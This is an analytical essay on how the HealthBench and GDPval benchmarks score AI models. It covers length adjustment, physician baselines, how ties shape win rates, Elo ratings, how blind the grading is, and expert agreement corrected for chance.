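Scores from different developers are harder to compare. Anthropic's figures for its own models come largely from in-house testing, including most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports results on both benchmarks. OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which the software company Vellum summarised, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a length-adjusted 60.9 on HealthBench Professional, behind Astra's 64.7. But AnotherWrapper's *HealthBench Professional* leaderboard (2026), which collects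 published scores, lists Fable 5 at 66, which would put it ahead of Astra.

The higher figure may not be adjusted for length. OpenAI's rule would deduct 5.1 points, exactly the difference, for an average answer of about 3,700 characters, and GPT-5.5's answers are about that long. Different settings or a different grader could also explain the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.02 on Hard in OpenAI's tests, but 0.205 when Inspect Evals ran 250 of the conversations with GPT-4o mini as the grader.

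As of 21 October 2026, the same leaderboard ranks Claude Sonnet 5.5 first of 17 models, with a score of 69.2, followed by Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with 66 each, Claude Opus 5.5 with 65.6 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 64.2. Given the discrepancy over Fable 5, this order is only a rough guide. A developer may also revise its own scores. Vellum's summary listed Astra at 63.4, and OpenAI later revised its values for the model because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

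### Physicians' own answers

OpenAI also had physicians write answers to HealthBench conversations and scored them with the same kind of rubric. Inspect Evals reports that physicians scored 0.13 without AI. Physicians given answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models to work with scored 0.31, and those given answers from the April 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and o3, scored 0.48. The April 2025 models scored 0.49 on their own. So the physicians improved the older models' answers, as The Decoder notes, but not the newer ones.

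The gap was much smaller on HealthBench Professional, where OpenAI let the physicians search the web. The Decoder reports that they scored 43.7, against 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in the ChatGPT for Clinicians workspace. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 without the workspace, so about 11 points of its 15-point lead over the physicians came with the workspace. The physicians scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and higher than xAI's Grok 4.20 (36.1). The choice of examples may have helped the physicians somewhat, since OpenAI favoured conversations that were difficult for its own models.

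The models may have scored higher because their answers are better or because the test suits the way they write. The doctors' score of 0.13 is hard to accept as a measure of medical skill, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 0.16 in OpenAI's results, and few people would conclude that it gave better medical advice than a practising doctor. OpenAI cautioned that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. A doctor might reply to a worried patient with three sentences and a question, which could be the right response but still miss most of an 11-line rubric.

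The physicians' brevity alone probably doesn't explain the 36-point gap. If they wrote 500 characters on average and the April 2025 models wrote 2,500, length would account for 12 points at OpenAI's rate for HealthBench. These lengths are guesses, and the rate may be steeper for very short answers, but length would have to matter three times as much as in OpenAI's correction to explain the whole gap. The rest could come from other habits that go with the format, such as listing warning signs nobody asked about, or from knowledge that the physicians didn't have readily available.

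The editing experiment is more informative because a physician who edits a model's answer begins with its format. If the April 2025 models had been leaving out important points, the physicians should have been able to raise the score by adding them, but the score didn't rise. This suggests that the models' answers were already good, at least on the points that rubrics list. The experiment can't show whether the physicians improved the answers in ways that no criterion covered. For example, cutting an irrelevant paragraph makes an answer easier to use but would leave the raw score unchanged or lower it.

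OpenAI has since run a comparison that relies less on counting points. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, and a separate panel of physicians judged them against answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model for free users. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* reports that the panel rated the model higher on accuracy, communication and completeness across 3,500 reviewed responses. OpenAI also found that the model was less likely than the physicians to miss a red flag or fail to ask for context. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that the model scored higher in all five of the evaluation's categories. The comparison is stronger evidence than a rubric score because a panel can penalise a fault that nobody listed. But OpenAI ran the study in-house and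 hasn't published it for outside review, and the physicians were again writing in the models' usual format.

There is also some independent evidence that HealthBench scores track clinicians' opinions, at least when comparing one AI tool with another. Researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested three general-purpose models and two specialised clinical tools, as described in TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On 500 HealthBench items, the general models scored between 77 and 88 and the clinical tools about 62. These scores are far above OpenAI's own, so the researchers presumably scored the items differently. Twelve clinicians then reviewed answers to 100 real clinical queries without knowing which tool had produced them, and the general models again did better. The study did not include answers written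 by physicians, so it doesn't show whether HealthBench is a reliable way to compare AI tools with doctors.

Models may also have had more practice at this kind of test. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria, which help researchers see where the models need work. Models improved this way will tend to do well on physicians' rubrics, even if they are never trained on HealthBench itself. This could be real progress, since the physicians ask for things that matter to patients. The doctors who wrote the comparison answers had no such preparation, and a short briefing on what the rubrics usually reward might have raised their scores considerably.

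On balance, the 0.13 mostly reflects the format, while the editing results and the panel's ratings make it likely that recent models write answers at least as good as those doctors write under the same conditions. Those conditions exclude much of what doctors do, such as examining the patient. A low rubric score also doesn't necessarily mean an answer is unsafe. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and, according to Singhal, rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark's conversations are harder, but its rubrics also cover more than safety and accuracy, so an answer with no false statements can still lose 41 points for what it leaves out.

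## How GDPval turns comparisons into a win rate, and what that rate rewards

In one GDPval task reproduced by Patwardhan and colleagues, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a procedure for booking the houses where new members can stay while they buy or build a home. The concierge is given two Word documents, one listing the booking steps and one containing screenshots, and has to produce a branded PDF that staff can use on screen or in print. About two-thirds of GDPval's tasks require using at least one reference file.

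OpenAI ran each model three times on every task in the gold subset, so a model would produce three PDFs for the concierge task. Three graders from the same occupation see the request and reference files and compare each PDF, unlabelled, with a human professional's. Each grader records a win, tie or loss for the model and gives a written reason. The model therefore receives nine verdicts per task, or 1,980 over the 220 tasks.

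The nine verdicts on a task share the same request and the same human deliverable, so they carry less information than nine verdicts on separate tasks. A win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 1.1 percentage points if all 1,980 verdicts were independent, and 3.4 points if the nine verdicts on each task always agreed. The true figure is between the two, so a gap of two or three points between models is weak evidence that one is better.

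### Counting ties

Suppose that a model's nine verdicts on the concierge task are four wins, three ties and two losses. There are at least four ways to turn them into a rate:

| Method | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 4 ÷ 9 | 44% |
| Wins or ties | 7 ÷ 9 | 78% |
| Each tie as half a win | 5.5 ÷ 9 | 61% |
| Ties left out | 4 ÷ 7 | 57% |

Someone could truthfully report either that the model beat the professional less than half the time or that it matched or beat the professional more than three-quarters of the time.

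OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) shows how much this matters with real models. It gives three rates for each, and the share of ties follows by subtraction:

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | "No ties" | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 37.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | 49.8% | 61.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% |

OpenAI doesn't explain the "no ties" column. Leaving ties out would give GPT-5.2 Thinking 63.1%, and counting them as half a win would give 60.4%. The published figure of 61.0% is closer to the second, and the same is true for the other two models. This may be because graders had to choose a winner even when they saw no real difference, and those choices split almost evenly.

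Ties were rare for GPT-5 and common for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The headline rate rose by 32.1 points between the two models, with 17.8 points coming from extra ties and 14.3 from extra wins. The extra ties could mean that the newer model's work was harder to distinguish from a professional's, or they could come from a change in the instructions to graders, which OpenAI does not discuss.

Ties also move the point at which a model equals the professionals. If a model and a professional are equally good and tie in a share $t$ of comparisons, each wins half of the rest, so the model's wins-or-ties rate is

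$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = 50\% + \frac{t}{2}$$

With 21.1% ties, a model needs a combined win-and-tie rate of 60.6% to win as often as it loses. A model at 55% would be above the 50% line usually drawn on charts, but it would win only 33.9% of comparisons and lose 45%. GPT-5.2 Thinking also passes the higher threshold, with 49.8% wins and 29.1% losses. OpenAI called it the company's first model to perform at or above the level of human experts, which is a fair description of these results.

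The win rate is easily confused with the rate of wins plus ties. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% as how often the AI did better than an expert, although the figure includes ties. In their cost estimates, Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as how often graders rate the model's work better, but they use 39.0% for GPT-5, which is close to its wins-or-ties rate and well above its clear-win rate of 35.5%. Epoch AI plots the leaderboard's "win rate" by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, so a reader who compares its chart with an OpenAI announcement could easily be comparing different quantities.

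### Results from 2025 to 2026

When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 followed with 38.8%, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had about 12%. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that model deliverables matched or beat the experts' in "just over half" of the tasks, which doesn't fit a best result of 47.6%. They changed the phrase to "just under half" in the final version.

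Later models did far better. The table shows wins or ties throughout.

| Model | Published | Wins or ties | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% | Professionals in the occupation |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | December 2025 | 70.9% | "Expert human judges" |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% | Not stated |
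| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% | Not stated |

The last three figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the one for GPT-5.4 from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. Neither announcement identifies the graders. The phrase "matching or exceeding industry professionals" in the GPT-5.4 announcement describes whose work the model was compared with, but does not specify who judged the comparisons. OpenAI also has an automated grader for these tasks, so professionals may not have done the grading behind the 2026 figures.

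GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, and OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 with a somewhat higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. The requests and reference files of the gold subset have also been public since the launch, so any developer can practise on them. These factors may explain part of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9% in seven months, but probably not most of it.

The rates are less useful for telling which recent model is best. If the nine verdicts on each task always agree, the standard error on GPT-5.5's 84.9% could be as high as 2.4 points, which is more than its lead over GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI offers for harder work, scored 82.3%, slightly below the ordinary version.

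### Replacing the human opponent

Patwardhan and colleagues expected models to approach the top of the scale. They argue that a win rate has no "upper limit" because, once models beat the human baseline too easily, a strong model's deliverables can replace it. A fixed rubric, by contrast, has a maximum score.

By July 2026, OpenAI's reporting had moved in this direction. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) has no win rate against professionals. It uses GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, built from OpenAI's GDPval tasks. GDPval-AA gives each model an Elo rating, a number borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

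$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the ratings. This is the same formula that reward models use to turn two scores into a probability, with different units. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,759.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol 1,747.8, which makes them almost even, at 52% to 48%. Sol's lead of 254 points over GPT-5.5 implies that it would win 81% of their comparisons. OpenAI's table doesn't state who or what judged them.

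Ratings like these can keep rising, but they no longer show how a model compares with a person. If every model on the list were worse than an accountant, the differences between their ratings could be the same. The numbers also have no fixed meaning over time. GPT-5.5 had 1,785 points on GDPval-AA in April and 1,493.7 on the benchmark's second version in July, though the model had not become worse.

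Comparing models with a human professional also had a practical drawback. Graders make mistakes, and if they pick the worse deliverable one time in ten, even a perfect model can't get above 90%, so models near that ceiling look more alike than they are. In April, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 84.9% against professionals and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 67.3%. If these were simple win probabilities, the formula would predict that GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 73% of the time. Artificial Analysis put GPT-5.5 about 470 points ahead, which implies 94%. The two tests may have used different judges and software, so the ceiling is only one possible explanation. Still, comparing two strong models with each other is probably a more sensitive way to rank them than comparing each with the same professional.

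Patwardhan and colleagues are right that comparisons can rank models indefinitely. But the question that made GDPval interesting, whether a model's work is as good as a professional's, has an end point, and the 2026 models are close to it.

### Format, accuracy and instructions

When GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets, slides and every other type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Patwardhan and colleagues credit Claude's document formatting and slide layout. This suggests that graders reward good design, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Tasks that end in plain text tend to come from different occupations than tasks that end in a slide deck. OpenAI also ran Claude through Anthropic's own app, to use the app's new feature for creating files, and ran GPT-5 with a separate set of tools, so Claude's advantage may come partly from the app.

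The first version of the paper says that GPT-5 excelled in accuracy, which it illustrates with correct calculations and careful following of instructions. The final version mentions only instruction following. The evidence for either claim is thin. Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure, with these results as a share of all samples:

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
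|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Failure to follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Formatting errors | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| All of these | 14.8% | 18.1% | 32.9% | 34.8% |

The published percentages match whole numbers out of 1,980, so they appear to be shares of 1,980 verdicts. If so, graders faulted GPT-5 for factual errors in 44 verdicts and Claude in 53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5 also has slightly more instruction failures than Claude, which makes it hard to understand why the final version praises GPT-5's instruction following.

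All four models lost more often by failing to follow instructions than through the other two types of failure combined. Instruction failures include missing files, missing sections and the wrong file format. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it. For example, a model might describe the concierge's procedure well in its reply but attach no PDF. Completeness therefore counts for a lot in GDPval, as it does in HealthBench, but GDPval judges it mainly against the request rather than a rubric the model never sees.

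However, the table gives a type of failure for only about 30% of the models' losses. GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons, but only 18.1% of its comparisons have a failure label. For Claude, the figures are 52.4% and 14.8%. In the first version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues note that the labels were left blank when a grader's reason was unclear. Many of the unlabelled losses may be cases where the model did nothing wrong but the professional did better.

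The low share of factual errors is also ambiguous, because models may have made few or graders may have noticed few. A missing section or a chart running off the page is obvious on opening the file, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may take an hour to find. GDPval's graders are experts and spend far longer checking than the evaluators who accepted wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study, but the work they check takes a professional most of a day to produce.

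### What a formatting check is worth

OpenAI ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring the effect of presentation. It gave GPT-5 a long prompt that required it, before submitting its work, to convert every page or slide to an image, check the images for cut-off or overlapping text, and run code to find blank pages. The prompt also banned unusual characters and limited the message accompanying the files to four sentences.

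GPT-5 followed much of this, and the share of runs in which it inspected its deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Better layout probably produced much of that gain, but not necessarily all. As one of the checks, the model had to summarise the request's instructions and match each to a part of the deliverable, which could prevent missing sections. OpenAI also let the model fetch web pages, had it produce four versions of each deliverable, and used GPT-5 to pick the best. Patwardhan and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes.

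Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort improved its performance by up to 6.1 points, so a developer could gain nearly as much from a page of instructions about checking. But with those instructions, GPT-5 removed an obvious fault from more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by only 5 points. If graders had mostly been judging by appearance, the rise should have been larger.

Graders can reasonably reward good presentation. Patwardhan and colleagues say GDPval should capture structure, style and aesthetics, and a client who receives an ugly slide deck has a reason to complain. But a single verdict doesn't show how a grader weighed appearance against substance. OpenAI quotes a GDPval judge who admired the layout and advice in one of GPT-5.2's outputs and added that "we still have some minor errors to correct". Another grader might have ruled against the output because of those errors.

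An auditor would want to know which of these happened, because a reward model could agree with the graders just by scoring their preferred layouts higher, as it can agree with raw HealthBench scores by scoring longer responses higher. The written reasons would help the auditor separately examine the comparisons that graders decided on substance.

### The size of a defeat

A loss in GDPval counts the same whether the model's report recommended fraud or was slightly less detailed than the professional's. In HealthBench, a physician can give a dangerous fault a penalty of 8 points and a clumsy phrase a penalty of 1. GDPval's graders can, however, respond to a danger that nobody listed in advance, and one such fault can make the model lose the comparison.

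Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a subset of the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated work "catastrophic" if using it would be harmful or dangerously wrong, as with a wrong diagnosis, and "bad" if it was unfit for use but not dangerous. The second column below extrapolates these ratings to the 61.2% of comparisons that GPT-5 lost, assuming that the subset was typical.

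| Rating | Share of the regraded losses | Implied share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable but subpar | About 48% | 29% |
| Bad | About 26% | 16% |
| Catastrophic | About 3% | 2% |
| Better than the human's | About 23% | 14% |

The most common rating was therefore that the work was usable but the professional's was better. That makes GPT-5 look more useful than its 38.8% wins-or-ties rate suggests. The 2% amounts to about one dangerous deliverable in 55, so a firm that used the model for a thousand such tasks without checking the work could expect around 18.

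Adding the 14% to GPT-5's rate would be wrong, because the second group of experts looked only at losses and so could only change verdicts in its favor. If they had also overturned 23% of the wins and ties, the rate would have risen from 38.8% to about 44%, not 53%. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the 23% is roughly what one would expect from the usual disagreement between experts, who agree 71% of the time.

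Checking only losses may also have missed some of the harm, because a well-presented deliverable could win its comparison despite a dangerous error. Nobody rated the professionals' work on the same scale, so it is unclear whether 2% is worse than what a client already risks by hiring a person.

An auditor who had only the win rate couldn't distinguish a model that makes many small mistakes from one that makes a few terrible ones. Suppose two models each lose 40 of 100 comparisons with a nurse's patient instructions. The first loses all 40 because its instructions are a bit long. The second loses 38 for the same reason and two because it gives a wrong dose. Both win or tie 60% of the time, but only the first is fit for use. Graders could reveal the difference with little extra work by also rating, after each comparison, how serious the worst fault in each deliverable is.

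### Small tasks and large ones

The rate also gives every task the same weight, although the tasks' estimated values in the gold subset range from $12.59 to $4,114.20. OpenAI estimated each value by multiplying the hours the task takes by the median wage for the occupation. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

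A rate weighted by value would therefore probably have been lower. As an invented example, suppose that four-fifths of the tasks are worth $100 each and a model wins 60% of them, while the rest are worth $1,500 each and it wins 30%. Its ordinary win rate is 54%. Weighted by value, it is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 100 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 1500 \times 30\%}{0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 1500} \approx 36\%$$

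The first number measures how often the model does well on a typical task, which is useful to a worker, while the second measures what share of the paid work it could win, which is useful to an employer. Neither is the one correct number, but the second matters more for GDPval's economic purpose. However, the pattern comes from the launch models, and the longest tasks may no longer be so difficult for models that win or tie 85% of the time.

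### How blind the comparison is

For a comparison to be fair, graders must not know which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the style or content of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that some models were recognisable. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. GPT-5's black squares must also have been a strong clue, at least to graders who had seen a few of its PDFs.

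This could push the results in either direction. A grader who worries about losing work to AI might mark down anything that looks machine-made, and one who is impressed by AI might do the opposite. If graders recognised the model in half of the comparisons, and this turned a win into a loss in one out of ten of those, the model's rate would be 5 points too low, which is as much as the whole gain from the formatting experiment. Some of that gain might have come from making GPT-5 harder to recognise, since the new prompt removed the squares and the unusual characters.

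OpenAI could have measured the problem by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they thought a person had made. If the win rate were the same whether graders guessed right or wrong, recognition would probably not matter much. Patwardhan and colleagues don't report such a check. A more drastic step would be to rewrite every deliverable in a neutral style, but that would remove part of what graders are supposed to judge.

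Grader bias is less of a concern for an auditor of a reward model if both outputs come from models. Graders may still recognise one company's style, but they can't favour human work over a model's.

### One professional per task

GDPval compares each model's output with one human deliverable per task, so the result depends on that professional's work as well as the model's. Suppose a model's budget would beat those of three accountants out of five. Its win rate on that task ought to be 60%. But OpenAI has only one of the five budgets, so most graders will prefer the model's if that one is among the three it would beat, and the human's otherwise. Adding graders doesn't help, because they all compare the same two files.

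Weak and strong human deliverables mostly cancel out over 220 tasks, but each occupation has only five gold tasks, which is too few for that. The standard error of a win rate near 50% could be as high as 22 points for an occupation, and 10 points for a sector with 25 tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues publish win rates by occupation, and a model's apparent strength in one occupation may be due to one or two poor human deliverables.

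Rankings of models within a sector are more reliable than the rates themselves, because every model's output was compared with work by the same professionals. TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 4.1 came first in eight of the nine sectors, which is good evidence that its overall lead did not depend on a few tasks. It is much less certain whether Claude equalled the professionals in a given sector.

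Because OpenAI recruited experienced professionals, the human work is less likely to be very poor, but it also sets a higher standard than the average worker's would. If there were no ties, a model could win less than 50% of its comparisons and still do better than a newcomer to the job.

If even 50 of the tasks had a second human deliverable, graders could compare the two professionals' work, and OpenAI would learn how often a model's result flips when the opponent changes.

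### Shorter instructions

GDPval's requests are unusually clear. They specify where to find the data, often how to approach the problem, and what the finished file should look like. People at work rarely get instructions this complete, and finding out what a manager wants can be a large part of the job.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to look in the reference files and how to format the result. Professionals graded the results, and GPT-5 did worse on the shortened requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. OpenAI used an earlier version of the gold subset for this test, so the rates can't be compared with the published ones.

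The drop is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. The human deliverables came from professionals who had written the tasks from their own work and knew what they wanted. Patwardhan and colleagues do not mention having anyone redo the tasks from the shorter requests. If nobody did, GPT-5 had to infer preferences that the professionals already knew. An accountant from another firm who received the short request might also have chosen the wrong format. To measure how well a model handles ambiguity, OpenAI would need to compare it with professionals who start with the same incomplete instructions.

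GDPval gives the model one attempt and no chance to ask questions, whereas an employee given a vague request can ask what it means. A model that returned a sensible question instead of a PDF would almost certainly lose the comparison. In HealthBench, the criteria on seeking context sometimes reward a model for asking.

OpenAI's announcements generally claim only what the test supports. They describe GDPval as measuring "well-specified" knowledge work, and GPT-5.5's 84.9% applies to that kind of work. GPT-5 was the only model tested with shortened prompts, and newer models may be better at filling in missing context, so the gap in performance between clear and vague requests could be smaller now.

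## How far experts agree with one another

GDPval's experts agree 71% of the time, and HealthBench's physicians agree on 77.5% of the cases that several of them judged. The two percentages measure different things, and guessing alone would produce a large part of each, so they don't show that a rubric makes experts agree more.

### What each figure counts

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each GDPval verdict into a number $H$, which is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is

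$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts match, 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie, and 0 if their verdicts are opposite. The published agreement figure, 70.8%, averages these scores over pairs of graders and then over deliverables. It leaves out 12 of the 220 gold tasks because OpenAI's automated grader could not handle them reliably.

Because of the half credit, pairs of graders gave identical verdicts somewhat less than 70.8% of the time. If one pair in ten combined a tie with a win, for example, those pairs would add 5 points to the figure despite disagreeing. With three graders, a deliverable scores 100% if they all agree and either 33% or 67% otherwise, so an average of 70.8% means they were unanimous on at most 56% of deliverables.

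HealthBench's figure comes from Borgohain and Mariathas, who use 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. A case is one reply paired with one of the 34 consensus criteria. Two to five physicians marked the criterion as met or not met, and the case is split if they disagreed. Since 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians, the split rate is almost the same as the rate at which two physicians disagree, which Borgohain and Mariathas estimate at 22.0%.

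A HealthBench physician answers one narrow question that someone else has framed, such as whether a reply directs a person in an emergency to medical care. A GDPval grader comparing two spreadsheets, for example, has to decide what matters in them as well as which is better.

Borgohain and Mariathas also quote OpenAI's own analysis, in which physicians agree with each other 55% to 75% of the time. This looks like a rounded version of another range they give, a macro F1 between physicians of 0.57 to 0.73 across themes. It is unlikely to be raw agreement (the share of identical judgments), because in their data that runs from 70% on seeking context to 81% on hedging (how a reply handles uncertainty).

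Macro F1 is a score for yes/no judgments that gives the "met" and "not met" answers equal weight, however rare one of them is. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written medical summaries, defines it as the plain average of two F1 scores, one for each answer. For "met", the formula is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{cases both mark met}}{\text{cases A marks met} + \text{cases B marks met}}$$

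Suppose two physicians judge 100 cases, and each marks 77 as met and 23 as not met. They agree on 66 of the "met" cases and 12 of the "not met" cases, so their raw agreement is 78%. The F1 is 0.86 (66/77) for "met" but only 0.52 (12/23) for "not met", which gives a macro F1 of 0.69. The physicians agree much less about which replies fail than about which pass, and an auditor usually cares more about the failures.

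### Allowing for chance

In that example, two physicians who marked 77 cases as met at random would still agree on about 65. Chance-corrected agreement, often written $\kappa$ (kappa), removes this:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_c}{1 - A_c}$$

$A$ is the observed agreement, and $A_c$ is the agreement that two graders with the same habits would reach by guessing. The resulting figure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level expected from guessing. Neither paper publishes this figure for its experts, so the values below are calculated from the published percentages and depend on assumptions.

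HealthBench's physicians marked 77.0% of criteria as met. If every physician guessed at that rate,

$$A_c = 0.77^2 + 0.23^2 = 0.646, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.775 - 0.646}{1 - 0.646} \approx 0.36$$

Macro F1 leads to a similar conclusion. When two graders mark the same share of cases as met, their macro F1 equals $(1+\kappa)/2$. Guessing therefore scores 0.5, and the range from 0.57 to 0.73 corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.14 to 0.46. In the theme with the lowest agreement, physicians agreed only a little more than they would have by guessing.

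For GDPval, the calculation also needs the shares of human wins, ties and model wins across all the graded deliverables. Assume 55%, 10% and 35%. Two guessers would give the same verdict 43.5% of the time, and one of them would call a tie while the other didn't in another 18%, which earns half credit:

$$A_c = 0.435 + 0.5 \times 0.18 = 0.525, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.708 - 0.525}{1 - 0.525} \approx 0.39$$

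The assumed shares are probably generous, because the human deliverable won about two-thirds of comparisons on average across the five launch models whose combined rates of wins and ties appear above or in the paper's cost estimates. Shares of 65%, 10% and 25% would give a chance agreement of 58.5% and a $\kappa$ of about 0.30. With either set of shares, the gap of nearly seven points between the raw figures is little evidence of which experts agree more.

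Patwardhan and colleagues say that the usual chance-corrected statistics are "less directly applicable" because their graders' scores are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss. This ordering is a reason to give partial credit for near misses, but agreement can still be corrected for chance. The calculation above does so by giving guessers the same partial credit.

Correcting for chance agreement can greatly change scores of this kind. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of grading in academic writing, two instructors independently graded each student's research proposal on 36 criteria and each peer review on 24. Their raw agreement, which gives partial credit for close grades, was 0.787. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can also account for the order of scores, was only 0.198.

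### Why weak models raise agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models. They give two reasons for this, that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and that graders are less likely to choose it. The first reason concerns real agreement, but the second would raise the agreement rate even if graders were guessing.

GPT-4o won or tied about 12% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked the human deliverable 88% of the time at random would agree on

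$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 = 79\%$$

of them. That is more than GDPval's experts managed over all the models, and it requires no ability to tell good work from bad. For a model that wins half its comparisons, guessers agree only 50% of the time. Chance agreement rises again once a model wins nearly everything, so raw agreement could go up for the strongest 2026 models without the graders becoming any more reliable.

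Some of the extra agreement on weak work is probably real, though. *Autorubric* (2026) compares the verdicts of two language models that applied the same criteria to three research assistants. The models' corrected agreement was 0.654 on the clearly weakest assistant and 0.398 on the best. This is only indirect evidence about experts, but it fits the common experience that it is easier to recognise a bad report than to pick the better of two good ones.

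Chance-corrected agreement can be low even when graders mostly agree, if nearly all their verdicts are the same. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios and mostly preferred the same simulator. Their raw agreement was substantial, but their $\kappa$ was −0.06, because graders who almost always choose the same side would often agree by chance. One of the physicians, a gastroenterologist, also judged the simulators comparable in 22 scenarios, most of them outside that specialty. A benchmark should therefore publish the raw figure, the corrected figure and the share of each verdict, since any one of them can mislead on its own.

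### Experts comparing research reports

An independent study provides a cleaner measure of agreement between people who compare two whole outputs. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same research question. For each pair, three experts from a pool of 16 read both reports in full, without knowing which system had written them, and had to choose one.

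Raw agreement was 71.4%, and all three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs of reports. Fleiss' kappa, a version of $\kappa$ for more than two graders, was 0.428 (95% confidence interval 0.412 to 0.444). The researchers randomised the order of the reports and did not allow ties, so two experts who guessed would agree about half the time. This estimate requires no assumption about how often experts chose each option.

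| | Judgment | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | One criterion, met or not met | 77.5% | 64.6% | 0.36 |
| GDPval | Better deliverable, half credit for a tie against a win or loss | 70.8% | 52.5% | 0.39 |
| Research reports | Better report, no ties | 71.4% | About 50% | 0.43 |

The first two corrected values come from the calculations above, and the third is the published one. They are too close to rank the methods, because GDPval's value depends so much on the assumed shares.

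The conditions were also different. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident errors and kept the two best for each question, which makes the choice harder and should lower agreement. Other steps should have raised it. The experts first had to match the researchers' answers on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs, and they shared an order of priorities for close calls, with answering the question first and coherence last. The study also had looser requirements for experts than GDPval, asking for a master's degree and an ability to read long reports critically but not a career in the subject.

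Agreement was higher for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Lv and colleagues attribute this to how verifiable a report's claims are. Agreement may vary similarly across the 44 occupations in GDPval's average, with accountants, for example, agreeing more than editors.

The table also compares single judgments, whereas HealthBench scores a reply on a whole rubric, so some disagreements over single criteria cancel out in the total. Suppose two physicians grade replies on 11 criteria worth one point each and disagree on 22.5% of them, in random directions. They would disagree on two or three criteria per reply, and their total scores would typically differ by about 14 points out of 100. Two different replies typically differ by about 42 points, going by the spread in Inspect Evals' runs. So physicians with the same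 rubric might rank replies fairly consistently even with a $\kappa$ of 0.36 on each criterion.

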